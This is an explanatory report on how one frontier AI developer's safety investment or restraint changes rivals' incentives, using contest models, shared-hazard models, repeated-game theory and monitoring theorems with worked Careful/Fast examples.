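# How one AI developer's safety investment affects its rivals' incentives in a race with several firms

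## What it means for one developer's safety spending to change a rival's incentives

A frontier developer is a firm that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A handful of these firms compete for customers, staff and investors, and each decides for itself how much to spend on making its models less likely to cause harm and how quickly to build stronger ones. If one spends more on safety or slows down, its rivals might follow, try to pull ahead, or carry on as before. Predicting their response requires both economic theory, whose tools predate the AI industry, and knowledge of how a few particular companies behave.

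Three companies led the field in late 2026. In November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked a model from Anthropic first in its Intelligence Index, one from OpenAI second and one from Google third (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A month earlier, it had scored the leading model at 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese firm Moonshot at 46, and models from DeepSeek and Z.ai at 32 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Meta trailed overall but led one of the index's nine tests.

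The leaders of these companies have said publicly that their choices depend on their rivals'. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins its analysis of AI competition with this exchange.

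Anthropic has since built the same worry into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models grow stronger. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. This argument assumes that a pause wouldn't change what rivals do. If it led them to pause as well, or to hurry, the effect on safety would be different. The policy does allow for some influence on rivals, because it lists setting an example among the ways Anthropic hopes to move the industry, and that can work only if rivals respond.

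### Safety investment and restraint

"Doing more for safety" can mean safety investment or restraint. Safety investment is money, staff or computing power that a firm spends on making its models less likely to cause harm. Restraint is advancing capabilities more slowly than the firm could, or stopping altogether. Safety work and capability research compete for the same chips, so investment and restraint often come together, but a firm can do either alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that each divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. A developer in this model can do more safety research by serving fewer customers, without slowing down. It can also slow down and use the spare chips to serve customers, without doing more safety research.

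Governments and companies already treat safety and development speed separately. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Gan points out that the accord has no terms on how fast they may develop AI.

A developer's restraint changes a rival's competitive position, because the developer will now arrive later. Its safety investment may leave their positions unchanged, or may even strengthen the developer. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), safety spending is hard to separate from product quality, and fierce competition should lead firms to spend a good deal on preventing many types of accident. A model that reliably does what a customer asked is both safer and easier to sell, so rivals have a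 commercial reason to match it. That reason is much weaker for forward-looking research on rare catastrophes, which the paper argues developers neglect.

Gan's calculations illustrate how developers can respond to a rival's restraint by slowing down somewhat, but to higher safety investment by speeding up. They use an illustrative scenario with several inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three developers race through the last stretch of AI development in 18 months, each with half of its computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan then holds one developer to almost no capability research. The other two cut their share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent (it would be 6 percent if the same limit bound all three). In a separate calculation, Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to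 25 percent. All three respond by putting the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. The comparison is loose because Gan changed one developer's behavior in the first calculation and all three developers' behavior in the second.

### Three routes of influence

A firm's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the others do. One developer's safety spending changes a rival's incentives if it changes the rival's best response. Two firms' choices are strategic complements if more of one by a firm makes its rivals want more of it too, and strategic substitutes if it makes them want less. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes a case of complements in which one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner and the others come under pressure to cut theirs. If that link is real, more testing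 by one company should also make the others want to test more. The choices would be substitutes if a developer responded to a rival's published safety research by shrinking its own safety team.

One developer's conduct can change a rival's best response by affecting the competition between them, the risk they share, or what each expects the other to do later.

The race is a contest, a competition for a prize in which being ahead raises the chance of winning. When one developer slows, its rivals' odds improve, which gives them a reason to speed up and a reason to slow down. As a developer's odds rise from one in three towards even, a month's lead becomes worth more to it, because a lead shifts the odds most when the race is close. But better odds also mean that it has more to lose in a catastrophe. In Gan's model, the balance between these effects depends on the winner's prize, Π, relative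 to what each developer keeps whoever wins, B. When N evenly matched developers race and one slows slightly, the others slow if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. For three developers, the threshold is a prize three times B. Gan's baseline is exactly at this threshold, so rivals don't respond when one developer slows slightly, and they slow only when it slows a lot.

A shared hazard is a risk of disaster that one firm's conduct creates and all firms bear. Whether a safer firm changes its rivals' best response depends on how the firms' risks combine. In Gan's model, each developer adds a separate hazard, and the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one. If one developer becomes safer, a rival's prospects improve by the same proportion whether that rival goes fast or slow, so the rival's best choice does not change. Safety knowledge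 that a developer keeps to itself therefore does not affect its rivals' pace in this model, as long as the developer's own pace stays the same.

Safety knowledge that every developer can use may lead them to speed up or slow down. In Gan's model, making safety research a quarter more productive for everyone would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept the same pace. But they speed up, because another month of delay now removes less danger, and the chance settles at 66 percent. If safety research starts out a quarter less productive than in the baseline, developers race at full speed. Raising its productivity to the baseline then slows them down, because waiting now yields enough safety to be worthwhile.

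Fudenberg and Koh combine the risks differently in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model of two firms, the danger comes from pushing the most advanced technology further, whoever does it. A firm that stops while its rival continues gives up profit without reducing the danger, but if the rival has already stopped, stopping too ends all further risk. If the danger is large relative to the profit from advancing, each firm therefore wants to stop if and only if the other does, which makes stopping a strong complement. If the danger is small, each firm prefers to continue whatever the other does. So one firm's restraint can have a large effect on its rival's incentives or none, depending on how dangerous the rivals think the technology is.

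A rival may also later reward or punish a firm's current choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The prospect of both racing in the future can give each a reason to hold back now. This incentive can exist even when a firm's choice doesn't affect its rivals' current odds or how much safety they would gain by slowing. But the firms must meet again, care enough about later payoffs, and find out what the others did.

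### An example: Careful or Fast

Suppose N firms each choose, at the same time, to be Careful or Fast. Going Fast gains a firm g but reduces every firm's payoff by h, including its own, where h < g < Nh.

This single round of choices is the stage game. A firm that switches from Careful to Fast gains g − h, which is positive, however many of the others go Fast. Fast is therefore always its best response. But if every firm goes Fast, each ends up with g − Nh, which is negative, although all of them would have had zero by staying Careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, a comparison that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the AI companies. Since g − h doesn't depend on what the others do, the choices in the stage game are neither complements nor substitutes. The example leaves out the contest, and the shared harm doesn't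 change any firm's best response within a round, so one firm can influence another's choice only through later rounds.

In the repeated game, the same firms play the stage game over multiple rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to next round's payoff relative to this round's. Monitoring is what each firm learns about the others' past choices. Firms know every past choice exactly under perfect monitoring, but under imperfect monitoring their information is noisy, partial or late. This information may be public (the same for every firm) or private (seen by only one firm).

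Assume perfect monitoring, and let every firm follow one rule: stay Careful as long as everyone always has, and after a single Fast move by anybody go Fast for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. The threat is credible, because going Fast is each firm's best response once the others do it. Now consider a firm that thinks of breaking ranks:

- If it stays Careful, it gets 0 in every round.
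- If it goes Fast, it gets g − h now and g − Nh in each later round. Those later rounds, discounted, add up to (g − Nh) × δ/(1 − δ).

Staying Careful pays at least as well when (g − h)(1 − δ) ≤ δ(Nh − g), which simplifies to

δ ≥ (g − h) / ((N − 1)h).

If g stays at 2 and the total harm from one Fast move, Nh, stays at 5, each firm bears a smaller share of that harm as the number of firms grows.

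| Firms (N) | Harm to each firm from one Fast move (h) | Gain this round from breaking ranks (g − h) | Lowest δ at which all stay Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 0.39 |
| Without limit | towards 0 | towards 2 | towards 0.40 |

The threshold rises because a firm in a larger group bears less of the harm it does, so breaking ranks is more tempting. But the temptation can never exceed 2, and the punishment is a loss of 3 in every later round whatever the number of firms. That is why the threshold levels off at 0.4. (The assumption about total harm matters. If h stayed at 1 however many firms there were, the punishment would grow with the group, and ten firms would need a discount factor of only 0.11.)

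A company that only discounts future profits can easily meet a threshold of 0.4. At an interest rate of 3 percent and one round a year, its δ is about 0.97. The threshold is harder to meet if a firm expects the race to end soon, because future payoffs count only if there is another round. A firm that sees a 70 percent chance that the current round will decide the race can give the next round a weight of at most 0.3, which is enough for cooperation among five firms but not among ten.

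With a hundred firms, one Fast move directly lowers each other firm's payoff by only 0.05, but it leads to a loss of 3 per round for everyone because all the others have made their conduct depend on it. A player is negligible if its choice barely changes what others observe or do, so that no one's future behaviour can depend on it. When everyone sees every move, having many firms does not make any of them negligible. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, make the general point that among finitely many players, perfect observation exposes even a small departure, and the others can punish it. Noisy observation can undo this result. A player is pivotal if its choice changes the collective outcome by more than a stated amount. Pivotal players may be rare among a hundred firms in a single round, but under the grim trigger every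 firm is pivotal.

The example is a case of the folk theorem, which says that patient players who observe one another well enough can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold it down to. Cooperation is one such outcome, but so are many worse ones, and Pai and colleagues note that having so many possible outcomes takes away much of the theory's predictive power. In the Careful/Fast game, everyone going Fast for ever is also an equilibrium, meaning that no firm gains by departing from it alone. A firm that switches to Careful loses g − h in every round, and its rivals' best response is still Fast. One firm's choice can therefore determine what its rivals do or have no effect on them, depending on which equilibrium they are in. The threshold is a condition for sustaining cooperation that already exists. Frontier developers are already racing, and the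 formula doesn't cover how one of them could get cooperation started.

### Four views of one developer's influence

On one view, a single developer among many has no lasting influence on its rivals. Its choice changes what they can observe so little that none of them will reward or punish it later, so each firm may as well act as if the game were played only once. The main support for this view comes from theorems about large groups with noisy monitoring, including those of Pai and colleagues.

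Others hold that rivals do notice but keep racing because the prize is too large or the danger seems too small. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, an executive gave a similar reason, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead" (quoted from *TIME* in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Axios reported a related fear among US developers and policymakers that slowing down unilaterally would cede the frontier to China.

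A more hopeful view is that rivals will show restraint if they can see others doing the same. They share the danger, and if it is large enough, each would rather slow down together than race. In their two papers, Fudenberg and Koh work out conditions under which self-interested firms would do so without government enforcement.

The remaining view is that a safety leader raises the standard for everyone by developing practices that rivals can copy and legislators can write into law. The usual example is Anthropic's first safety framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

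The view that rivals will keep racing if one developer slows down is often compatible with the view that a leading developer can set safety standards for others, because the first is about restraint and the second is mostly about safety investment. A company's rivals could copy its safety framework and still ignore its decision to slow down.

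## The view that one developer among many has no lasting influence

The grim trigger can keep a hundred firms Careful because each of them sees every move exactly. Theories of large markets often assume instead that nobody notices what one small firm does. In a model with a continuum of players (so many that each has no weight at all), one player's move leaves every total unchanged, so nobody can respond to it. With any finite number of players, the others can respond if they see the total exactly. Pai and colleagues call this difference a seeming discontinuity, and researchers have tried to bridge it in a few papers by making observation noisy. With enough noise, a small player in a large group is almost as invisible as a player in a continuum.

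The view that one developer has no lasting influence is based on papers about markets, cartels and voluntary cooperation in general, so applying their results to AI developers is an inference.

### Small firms behind a noisy total

Green (1982; first published as an article in 1980) asked in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* whether firms in a large market can collude. George Stigler had described collusion that lasts because each firm expects the others to notice and retaliate if it undercuts them. Green found that firms in a market with many participants are "not visible enough" for such collusion, unless they have extraordinarily precise information. One of Green's two models enlarges a small market by adding copies of it, so the number of firms grows while the ratio of firms to consumers and the competitive price stay the same.

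Green considered only trigger strategies, in which firms cooperate until a signal sets off a punishment. Sabourian (1990), in *Anonymous repeated games with a large number of players and random outcomes*, covered every equilibrium whose threats the players would carry out. Players in this model see a random signal whose probabilities depend only on the share of players who chose each action. Under some further conditions, their play in the repeated game is approximately an equilibrium of a single round.

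Both results assume that a small change in those shares has only a small effect on the signal. An alarm that sounds whenever anyone defects violates this assumption. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, use such an alarm to show how much noise matters. Without noise, every player is pivotal, and groups of any size can cooperate with the same patience. But if each player defects by accident one time in ten, the alarm sounds even when everyone intends to cooperate, in 41 percent of rounds with five players and in more than 99.9 percent with a hundred. With a hundred players, the alarm therefore reveals almost nothing about whether a particular player defected on purpose.

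The players in Green's and Sabourian's models are anonymous because others observe only the total of their actions. Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998), in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, dropped this assumption and studied games between one large player and many small ones, in which each small player is observed separately, but with noise. As the number of small players grows, the equilibria still converge to those of a game with a continuum of them, provided that the number of actions open to the large player stays bounded. So small players can be negligible even when others know who they are. Intuitively, a large player with only a few possible responses cannot tailor one to each of thousands of small players. By inference, a government would be a large player of this kind if it could only allow or halt all AI training at once, but not if it could fine each developer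 separately.

### How much the future can deter

These earlier results concern the limit as the number of players grows without bound. Pai and colleagues instead calculated how much cooperation a given amount of noise allows. A simple version of their argument has four steps.

Scale payoffs so that they always lie between 0 and 1, and let all firms see the same public signal after each round. Let V(s) be a firm's average payoff per round from the next round on, if the signal is s. The firm's payoff from the whole game is then (1 − δ) times this round's payoff plus δ times the expected value of V(s). (The factor 1 − δ is there so that earning 1 in every round is worth exactly 1.)

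- Suppose a firm could gain Δ this round by departing from what the others expect of it. This adds (1 − δ)Δ to its payoff from the whole game.
- Its departure also changes the odds of what the others see. Let γ be the most by which it can change the probability of any set of signals.
- At worst for the firm, all of this probability moves from signals that lead to a future payoff of 1 to signals that lead to 0. The expected value of V(s) then falls by γ, which costs the firm δγ.
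- In equilibrium departing cannot pay, so (1 − δ)Δ is at most δγ.

The future can therefore deter a one-round gain of at most

Δ = δγ/(1 − δ).

If γ is tiny, each firm must be doing nearly the best it can in each round, whatever happened before, so repeating the game adds almost nothing.

The exact theorem of Pai and colleagues has the limit δ(ε + γ)/(1 − δ), which is the same when ε is zero. The two numbers come from differential privacy, a condition that Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database. It requires that changing one person's record barely changes the odds of any published result. Pai and colleagues apply it to players and signals. If P is the probability of some set of signals before a player changes its action, and P′ is the probability afterwards, the condition is

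e^(−ε) P′ − γ ≤ P ≤ e^ε P′ + γ.

ε allows for a proportional change in the probability and γ for an absolute one. With ε at 0.1 and γ at zero, one player could raise the probability of a signal by at most about 10 percent of its value. Pai and colleagues use the condition because a signal that hides one person's record hides one player's move equally well, not because they are concerned with privacy.

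Green and Sabourian's measure of influence is the case where ε is zero. The more general version helps when players see several noisy signals, such as a price and a survey. The signals' γs add up, but the combined ε grows only roughly with the square root of the number of signals. Players can't get around the condition by analyzing the signal, because anything they compute from it satisfies the same condition.

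Pai and colleagues extend the theorem to players who also remember their own past moves and to players who each receive a private signal. With private signals, play in each round must be close to a correlated equilibrium, in which players may act on related information but none can gain by changing only its own action.

How quickly influence fades depends on what the players see. If they see the share of players taking each action, plus a fixed amount of random error, the limit on what future consequences can deter falls almost in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of players. If they see the actions of k randomly chosen players, γ is k/N. Pai and colleagues conclude that collusion may be impossible among many firms that choose how much to produce but see only the market price, which moves with random changes in demand.

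The theorem implies that a large group that cannot sustain cooperation through threats also cannot use threats to sustain anything worse than a one-round equilibrium. For AI developers, this would mean that a negligible firm's choices provoke neither lasting retaliation nor lasting imitation.

### Noisy totals in the Careful/Fast example

Suppose that firms in the Careful/Fast example cannot see one another's moves. An inspector checks every firm, misreads each move with probability 0.1, and publishes only the total number of Fast moves recorded. When all firms are Careful, the inspector still records about a tenth of them as Fast. A firm that switches to Fast raises the expected total by 0.8, however many firms there are. But misreadings typically make the total vary by about 0.7 with five firms, 3 with a hundred and 30 with ten thousand, so the switch is harder to detect when there are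 more firms.

When the other firms are Careful, γ is 0.8 times the probability of their most likely total. With five firms, the most likely total for the other four is zero. This has a probability of 0.9⁴, or 0.656, so γ is about 0.52.

The table compares the size of the gain that future consequences can deter with the gain a firm gets by deviating. As before, g is 2 and Nh is 5. Dividing the firm's gain by the gap between its best and worst possible payoffs puts both quantities on the same scale from 0 to 1.

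| Firms (N) | γ | Most that the future can deter at δ = 0.9 | Gain from breaking ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 4.7 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

With five firms, the limit of 4.7 has no effect, because no gain can exceed 1. With a hundred firms, the limit is still more than three times the gain from defecting, so the theorem doesn't exclude cooperation. The theorem begins to rule out full cooperation at around 1,100 firms. With ten thousand, no firm can choose Careful in any round with a probability above about one third, and this ceiling falls towards zero as the group grows.

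The limit assumes the harshest imaginable punishment, so firms may not be able to deter a gain that falls below it. But five firms can cooperate here. For example, they can all stay Careful until the published total reaches two, then draw lots, with a one in five chance that cooperation collapses and they all go Fast for good. A firm that goes Fast gains 1 and raises the chance that the total reaches two from 8 to 31 percent, which adds almost 5 percentage points to the chance of a collapse. After a collapse, the firm would lose 2.6 in each later round, and at δ = 0.9 all later rounds together count nine times as much as the current one. The expected loss is therefore about 1.1, slightly more than the gain.

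The inspector's mistakes cause a collapse in 1.6 percent of rounds, which lowers each firm's average payoff from zero to −0.38 a round. That is still far better than the −3 it gets if everyone races. With a hundred firms that are just as patient, however, no plan of this kind works, because a firm gains 1.95 by going Fast and the best trigger deters a gain of only about 0.75. So cooperation can break down in groups much smaller than those to which the theorem applies.

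### How much information a large group needs

A model that holds patience fixed as the number of firms grows does not show how the two trade off. Sugaya and Wolitzky let group size, patience and the quality of monitoring vary together. In their model, each player's action leads to an individual outcome that is partly random. This randomness is independent across players, and the public signal depends only on the individual outcomes.

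Channel capacity, C, a concept from information theory, measures the quality of monitoring. It is the most that seeing the signal can reduce uncertainty, on average, about what happened to all the players. Dividing C by the number of players, N, gives the per-capita channel capacity. Capacity can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible signals. The inspector's total for ten thousand firms has 10,001 possible values, so it carries at most 13.3 bits, or 0.0013 bits per firm. For five firms, the maximum is 0.52 bits per firm.

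Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cooperation is impossible if the discount rate, 1 − δ, is much larger than C/N. A signal that responds strongly to one player's action must carry a lot of information about that player. Because the players' luck is independent, the information about each of them cannot add up to more than C. So the average player's influence on the signal is small if C/N is small, and the average gain that the future can deter is at most proportional to

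√(δ/(1 − δ) × C/N).

When players are very patient, this result applies to much smaller groups than the earlier results did. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that the older arguments can exclude cooperation only if (1 − δ)²N is large relative to the logarithm of the number of signals, whereas theirs requires (1 − δ)N to be large relative to C. At δ = 0.99, (1 − δ)²N is N/10,000 and (1 − δ)N is N/100.

*Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) makes this improvement by averaging incentives over the whole game instead of examining each round separately. A group can give a player a very strong incentive in one round by making the future depend heavily on that round, but other rounds must then matter less. Suppose the group reviews each player's record every 100 rounds. The variation due to luck grows with the square root of the record's length, so one round's conduct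 decides the result in roughly one review in ten. An argument that treats every round as potentially decisive therefore overstates how much the group can deter.

The 2026 theorem limits the average player's incentives, so a few players can be exceptions. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a market with one seller and many buyers, in which only the seller is tempted to cheat. Watching the seller is enough to keep quality high, even with a million buyers. The same reasoning might apply to an AI industry with hundreds of companies if only a few were close enough to the frontier to be tempted to race.

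Large groups can also cooperate if the monitoring is good enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky's near-converse shows that cooperation is possible under suitable monitoring if (1 − δ)N log N is small relative to C, a condition that differs from their impossibility condition only by the factor log N. The monitoring they use is random auditing, in which each player's name and outcome become public with a fixed probability each round. This probability has to be large relative to (1 − δ) log N. The natural logarithm of N is 1.6 for five firms and 9.2 for ten thousand, so a huge group needs only a few times as much auditing per firm as a small one.

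Suppose the inspector in the Careful/Fast example audits each firm with probability 0.1 and publishes the result by name, still making one mistake in ten. Going Fast then raises a firm's chance of a bad report by 0.08, whether it has four rivals or ten thousand. At δ = 0.9, future losses can deter a gain of up to 0.72, which is more than the 0.29 that a firm in a large group gains by going Fast while the others stay Careful. When the inspector checked all ten thousand firms but published only the total, the limit was 0.10.

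Identifying the firm responsible matters because it lets the group punish that firm instead of everybody. Sugaya and Wolitzky also study collective punishments, such as price wars, in which all players gain or lose together. These fail in large groups unless 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large relative to N, however good the monitoring. Suppose the group punishes everyone whenever too few players seem to have cooperated. If the threshold is lenient, one player's action is very unlikely to affect whether the group punishes. If it is strict, accidental punishments are so frequent that cooperation is hardly worthwhile.

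Sugaya and Wolitzky compare this finding with an argument by the philosopher David Hume. Hume wrote that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand people can't, because each will try to leave the work to the others. But Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that large groups do cooperate when they can single out offenders. For example, the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel, organizes more than 7,000 producers. It monitors their sales, and those who break its rules can face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms.

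The group can punish a single offender even in the Careful/Fast example, which is equivalent to a public goods game that Sugaya and Wolitzky analyze. It can let firms with a good record go Fast occasionally, while a firm with a bad audit must stay Careful. This punishes the offender without any firm having to start a race.

### Players who never cooperate

An offender will accept such a penalty only if refusing would be worse, and some players may refuse to cooperate whatever happens. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, show that the mere possibility of such players can prevent cooperation in a large group, even if everyone sees every move perfectly and is extremely patient. In the other theorems, greater patience and better monitoring can restore cooperation.

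Suppose each of a hundred firms has an independent one in ten chance of being a "bad apple" that always goes Fast. If there are nine bad apples and a rational firm imitates them, the group looks as if it has ten. Nine and ten are about equally likely, so the other firms learn almost nothing from the extra Fast firm and have little reason to respond. The imitator therefore does about as well as a real bad apple. If rational firms were usually Careful, bad apples would do better than rational firms, and a rational firm would gain by imitating them. So in equilibrium, rational firms must also go Fast most of the time.

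The proof requires a smooth distribution, in which having n bad apples is about as likely as having n + 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky derive a limit on how often rational players can cooperate, based on the distribution's smoothness and how much more a defector earns than a cooperator. In the Careful/Fast example, if each firm has a one in ten chance of being a bad apple, rational firms can be Careful at most 59 percent of the time in a group of a hundred and at most 6 percent in a group of ten thousand. With five firms, the limit exceeds 100 percent, so it rules nothing out.

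This theorem assumes that players are anonymous, meaning that a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action. If players instead meet in pairs and recognize their partners, each can cooperate with those who have cooperated with it and defect against those who haven't. A bad apple then prevents cooperation only in its own relationships. But this works only if 1 − δ is small relative to 1/N, because any two players in a large group rarely meet.

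Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, extend the result to groups that can reward or punish particular players. Cooperation still fails in a large group if a player who always defects is sure to do better than the group's average, but it is possible if the others can hold defectors below that average. For example, players can sustain voluntary contributions to a public good by imposing fines that the offender cannot refuse, but not by sending money to contributors, because a player who never contributes or sends money keeps its own money and still enjoys the public good. A single rational payer with enough money can also induce the others to contribute by rewarding those who do.

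Cooperation also depends on how widely its benefits spread. In one of the paper's examples, a player who helps a partner bears a cost C, the partner gains B, and everyone else gains X. If X is greater than (B − C)/2, defectors always do better than average and cooperation fails in large groups. If X is smaller, the others can exclude defectors from enough of the benefits, and patient players can cooperate. Safety in AI development resembles the case with a large X, since a lower risk of catastrophe benefits the firms that race as much as those that hold back. If there were very many developers, this would suggest that praise or imitation among them could not sustain restraint, but that fines or a wealthy outside funder might.

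### Why a few identifiable developers fall outside the theorems

The theorems about noisy signals assume that the players' patience is fixed and that the group is so large that one player hardly affects what the others see. The results on bad apples don't require noise or fixed patience, but they do require a large group and real uncertainty about how many of its members will never cooperate. There are few leading AI developers, and their rivals can identify each one. Rivals can see directly when one of them releases a model or announces a pause, without having to infer it from an industry total.

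Suppose five firms have a δ of 0.9 and the inspector publishes a separate report on each, with one mistake in ten. γ is then 0.8, and the limit on what the future can deter is 7.2, far above the 0.20 a firm gains by defecting. The limit would rule out full cooperation only if the inspector were wrong about 49 percent of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, since the folk theorem also allows all five firms to race, but no theorem about large groups shows that these firms can't influence one another.

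Even for a small group, the limit can fall below the gain if members care little about the future or can see very little of each other's choices. For five firms that expect the race to end soon (δ = 0.3) and see only a published total, the limit is 0.22 if the inspector makes one mistake in ten and 0.11 if the inspector makes two. The second figure is below the gain of 0.20, so the five can't all be sure to stay Careful. Separate reports on each firm would raise that figure to 0.26. If rivals cannot see a choice at all, such as how much computing power a developer uses for safety research, γ is zero for that choice, and the developer has no influence of this kind through it, even on a single rival.

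These limits also apply only to influence through later rewards and punishments. According to the theorems, negligible players end up close to an equilibrium of a single round, which in the Careful/Fast example means that everyone goes Fast. In other games everyone can hold back without any threat of later punishment, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* when the danger is large. One developer's restraint could also affect its rivals within the round, through the contest or the shared hazard. Pai and colleagues' examples of large games mostly exclude such effects because one player's action has little impact on anyone else's payoff, but with three companies at the frontier, the impact could be large.

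## The view that rivals keep racing when one developer slows down

Three or four identifiable developers can easily notice when one of them slows down, but noticing doesn't give the others a reason to slow down too. They may conclude that the prize has become easier to win. This view doesn't depend on there being many firms and could hold with only two.

Some developers have argued for versions of this view themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that one company could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated stop because it would mainly change who is in front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access whatever its rivals did. But he proposed limiting the speed of progress through coordination among developers, which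 would let them slow down without "sacrificing commercial advantage".

The best-known models of AI races give much stronger support to the claim that firms will race if left to themselves than to the claim that rivals won't respond if one firm slows down. The two claims are easy to confuse.

### Trading safety for speed

The first of these models comes from a short report by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has:

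- a capability, c, drawn at random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely
- a safety level, s, which it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety)
- a score, c − s, and the team with the highest score wins
- an enmity, e, between 0 and 1, which measures how much it minds another team winning.

The winner's AI works with probability s, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 after a disaster, so e measures how much less a team values a rival's success than its own. If μ, the importance of capability in the race, is large, capability mostly decides who wins and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

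Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail. This costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

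s = μ/(en),

or the teams choose total safety if this is more than 1. With three teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), each team's safety level is one third and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. Halving the enmity would halve the chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach this point gradually, each cutting its safety slightly in response to the others' cuts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to companies and describes the same race to the bottom. It also explains why a company might prefer a rival's success to a disaster. Being first may bring only a modest advantage, or a disaster may threaten the wider economy.

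Teams that cut safety because others do should also raise it when others do. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model only for teams that all choose their safety freely, but their assumptions also determine what happens if one team commits to total safety. In the example with three teams, the other two then raise their safety from 0.33 to 0.48, because each now has almost an even chance of winning and so has more to lose from a faulty AI. The chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 percent, almost entirely because of this response. If the other two didn't respond, it would fall only to 66 percent, because the safe team would win just one race in 81.

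If the teams know one another's capabilities, the effect of one dropping out depends on which team it is. The most capable team always wins, but it must keep its safety low enough that the runner-up wouldn't gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by Δ in capability, it can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, its safety level is 0.2. If the runner-up left the race and the next team was 0.5 behind the leader, the leader could raise its safety to 0.5. If a team further back left instead, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.2.

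### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's model replaces this single moment of danger with a period during which every developer adds to the risk. The period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a share x of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout the period.

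That share determines T(x), the number of months the developer needs to reach the end. Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent delays the developer by only 4.1 months, from 18 to 22.1, because computing power doubles every six months and quadrupling research computing power only doubles the speed of research.

A developer's payoff is the product of three terms:

(chance that no catastrophe happens) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

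The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−H), where H is the industry's cumulative hazard, the sum of its monthly hazard rates over the whole period. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of 1.39. If N developers all move at the same speed, each contributes 1/N of the total. Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that part of the hazard comes from each month a model is in use and part from each step to a stronger model. Safety knowledge reduces both parts.

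The second term discounts later arrival at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month. The third is the developer's reward if everyone survives. It keeps B in any case and wins the prize Π with probability p, which depends on arrival dates through a logit contest:

p = e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all developers).

Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the contest rewards speed. If κ were zero, the winner would be random, while if it were very large, the first developer to arrive would almost certainly win. Gan uses 0.075, which gives a developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three were level.

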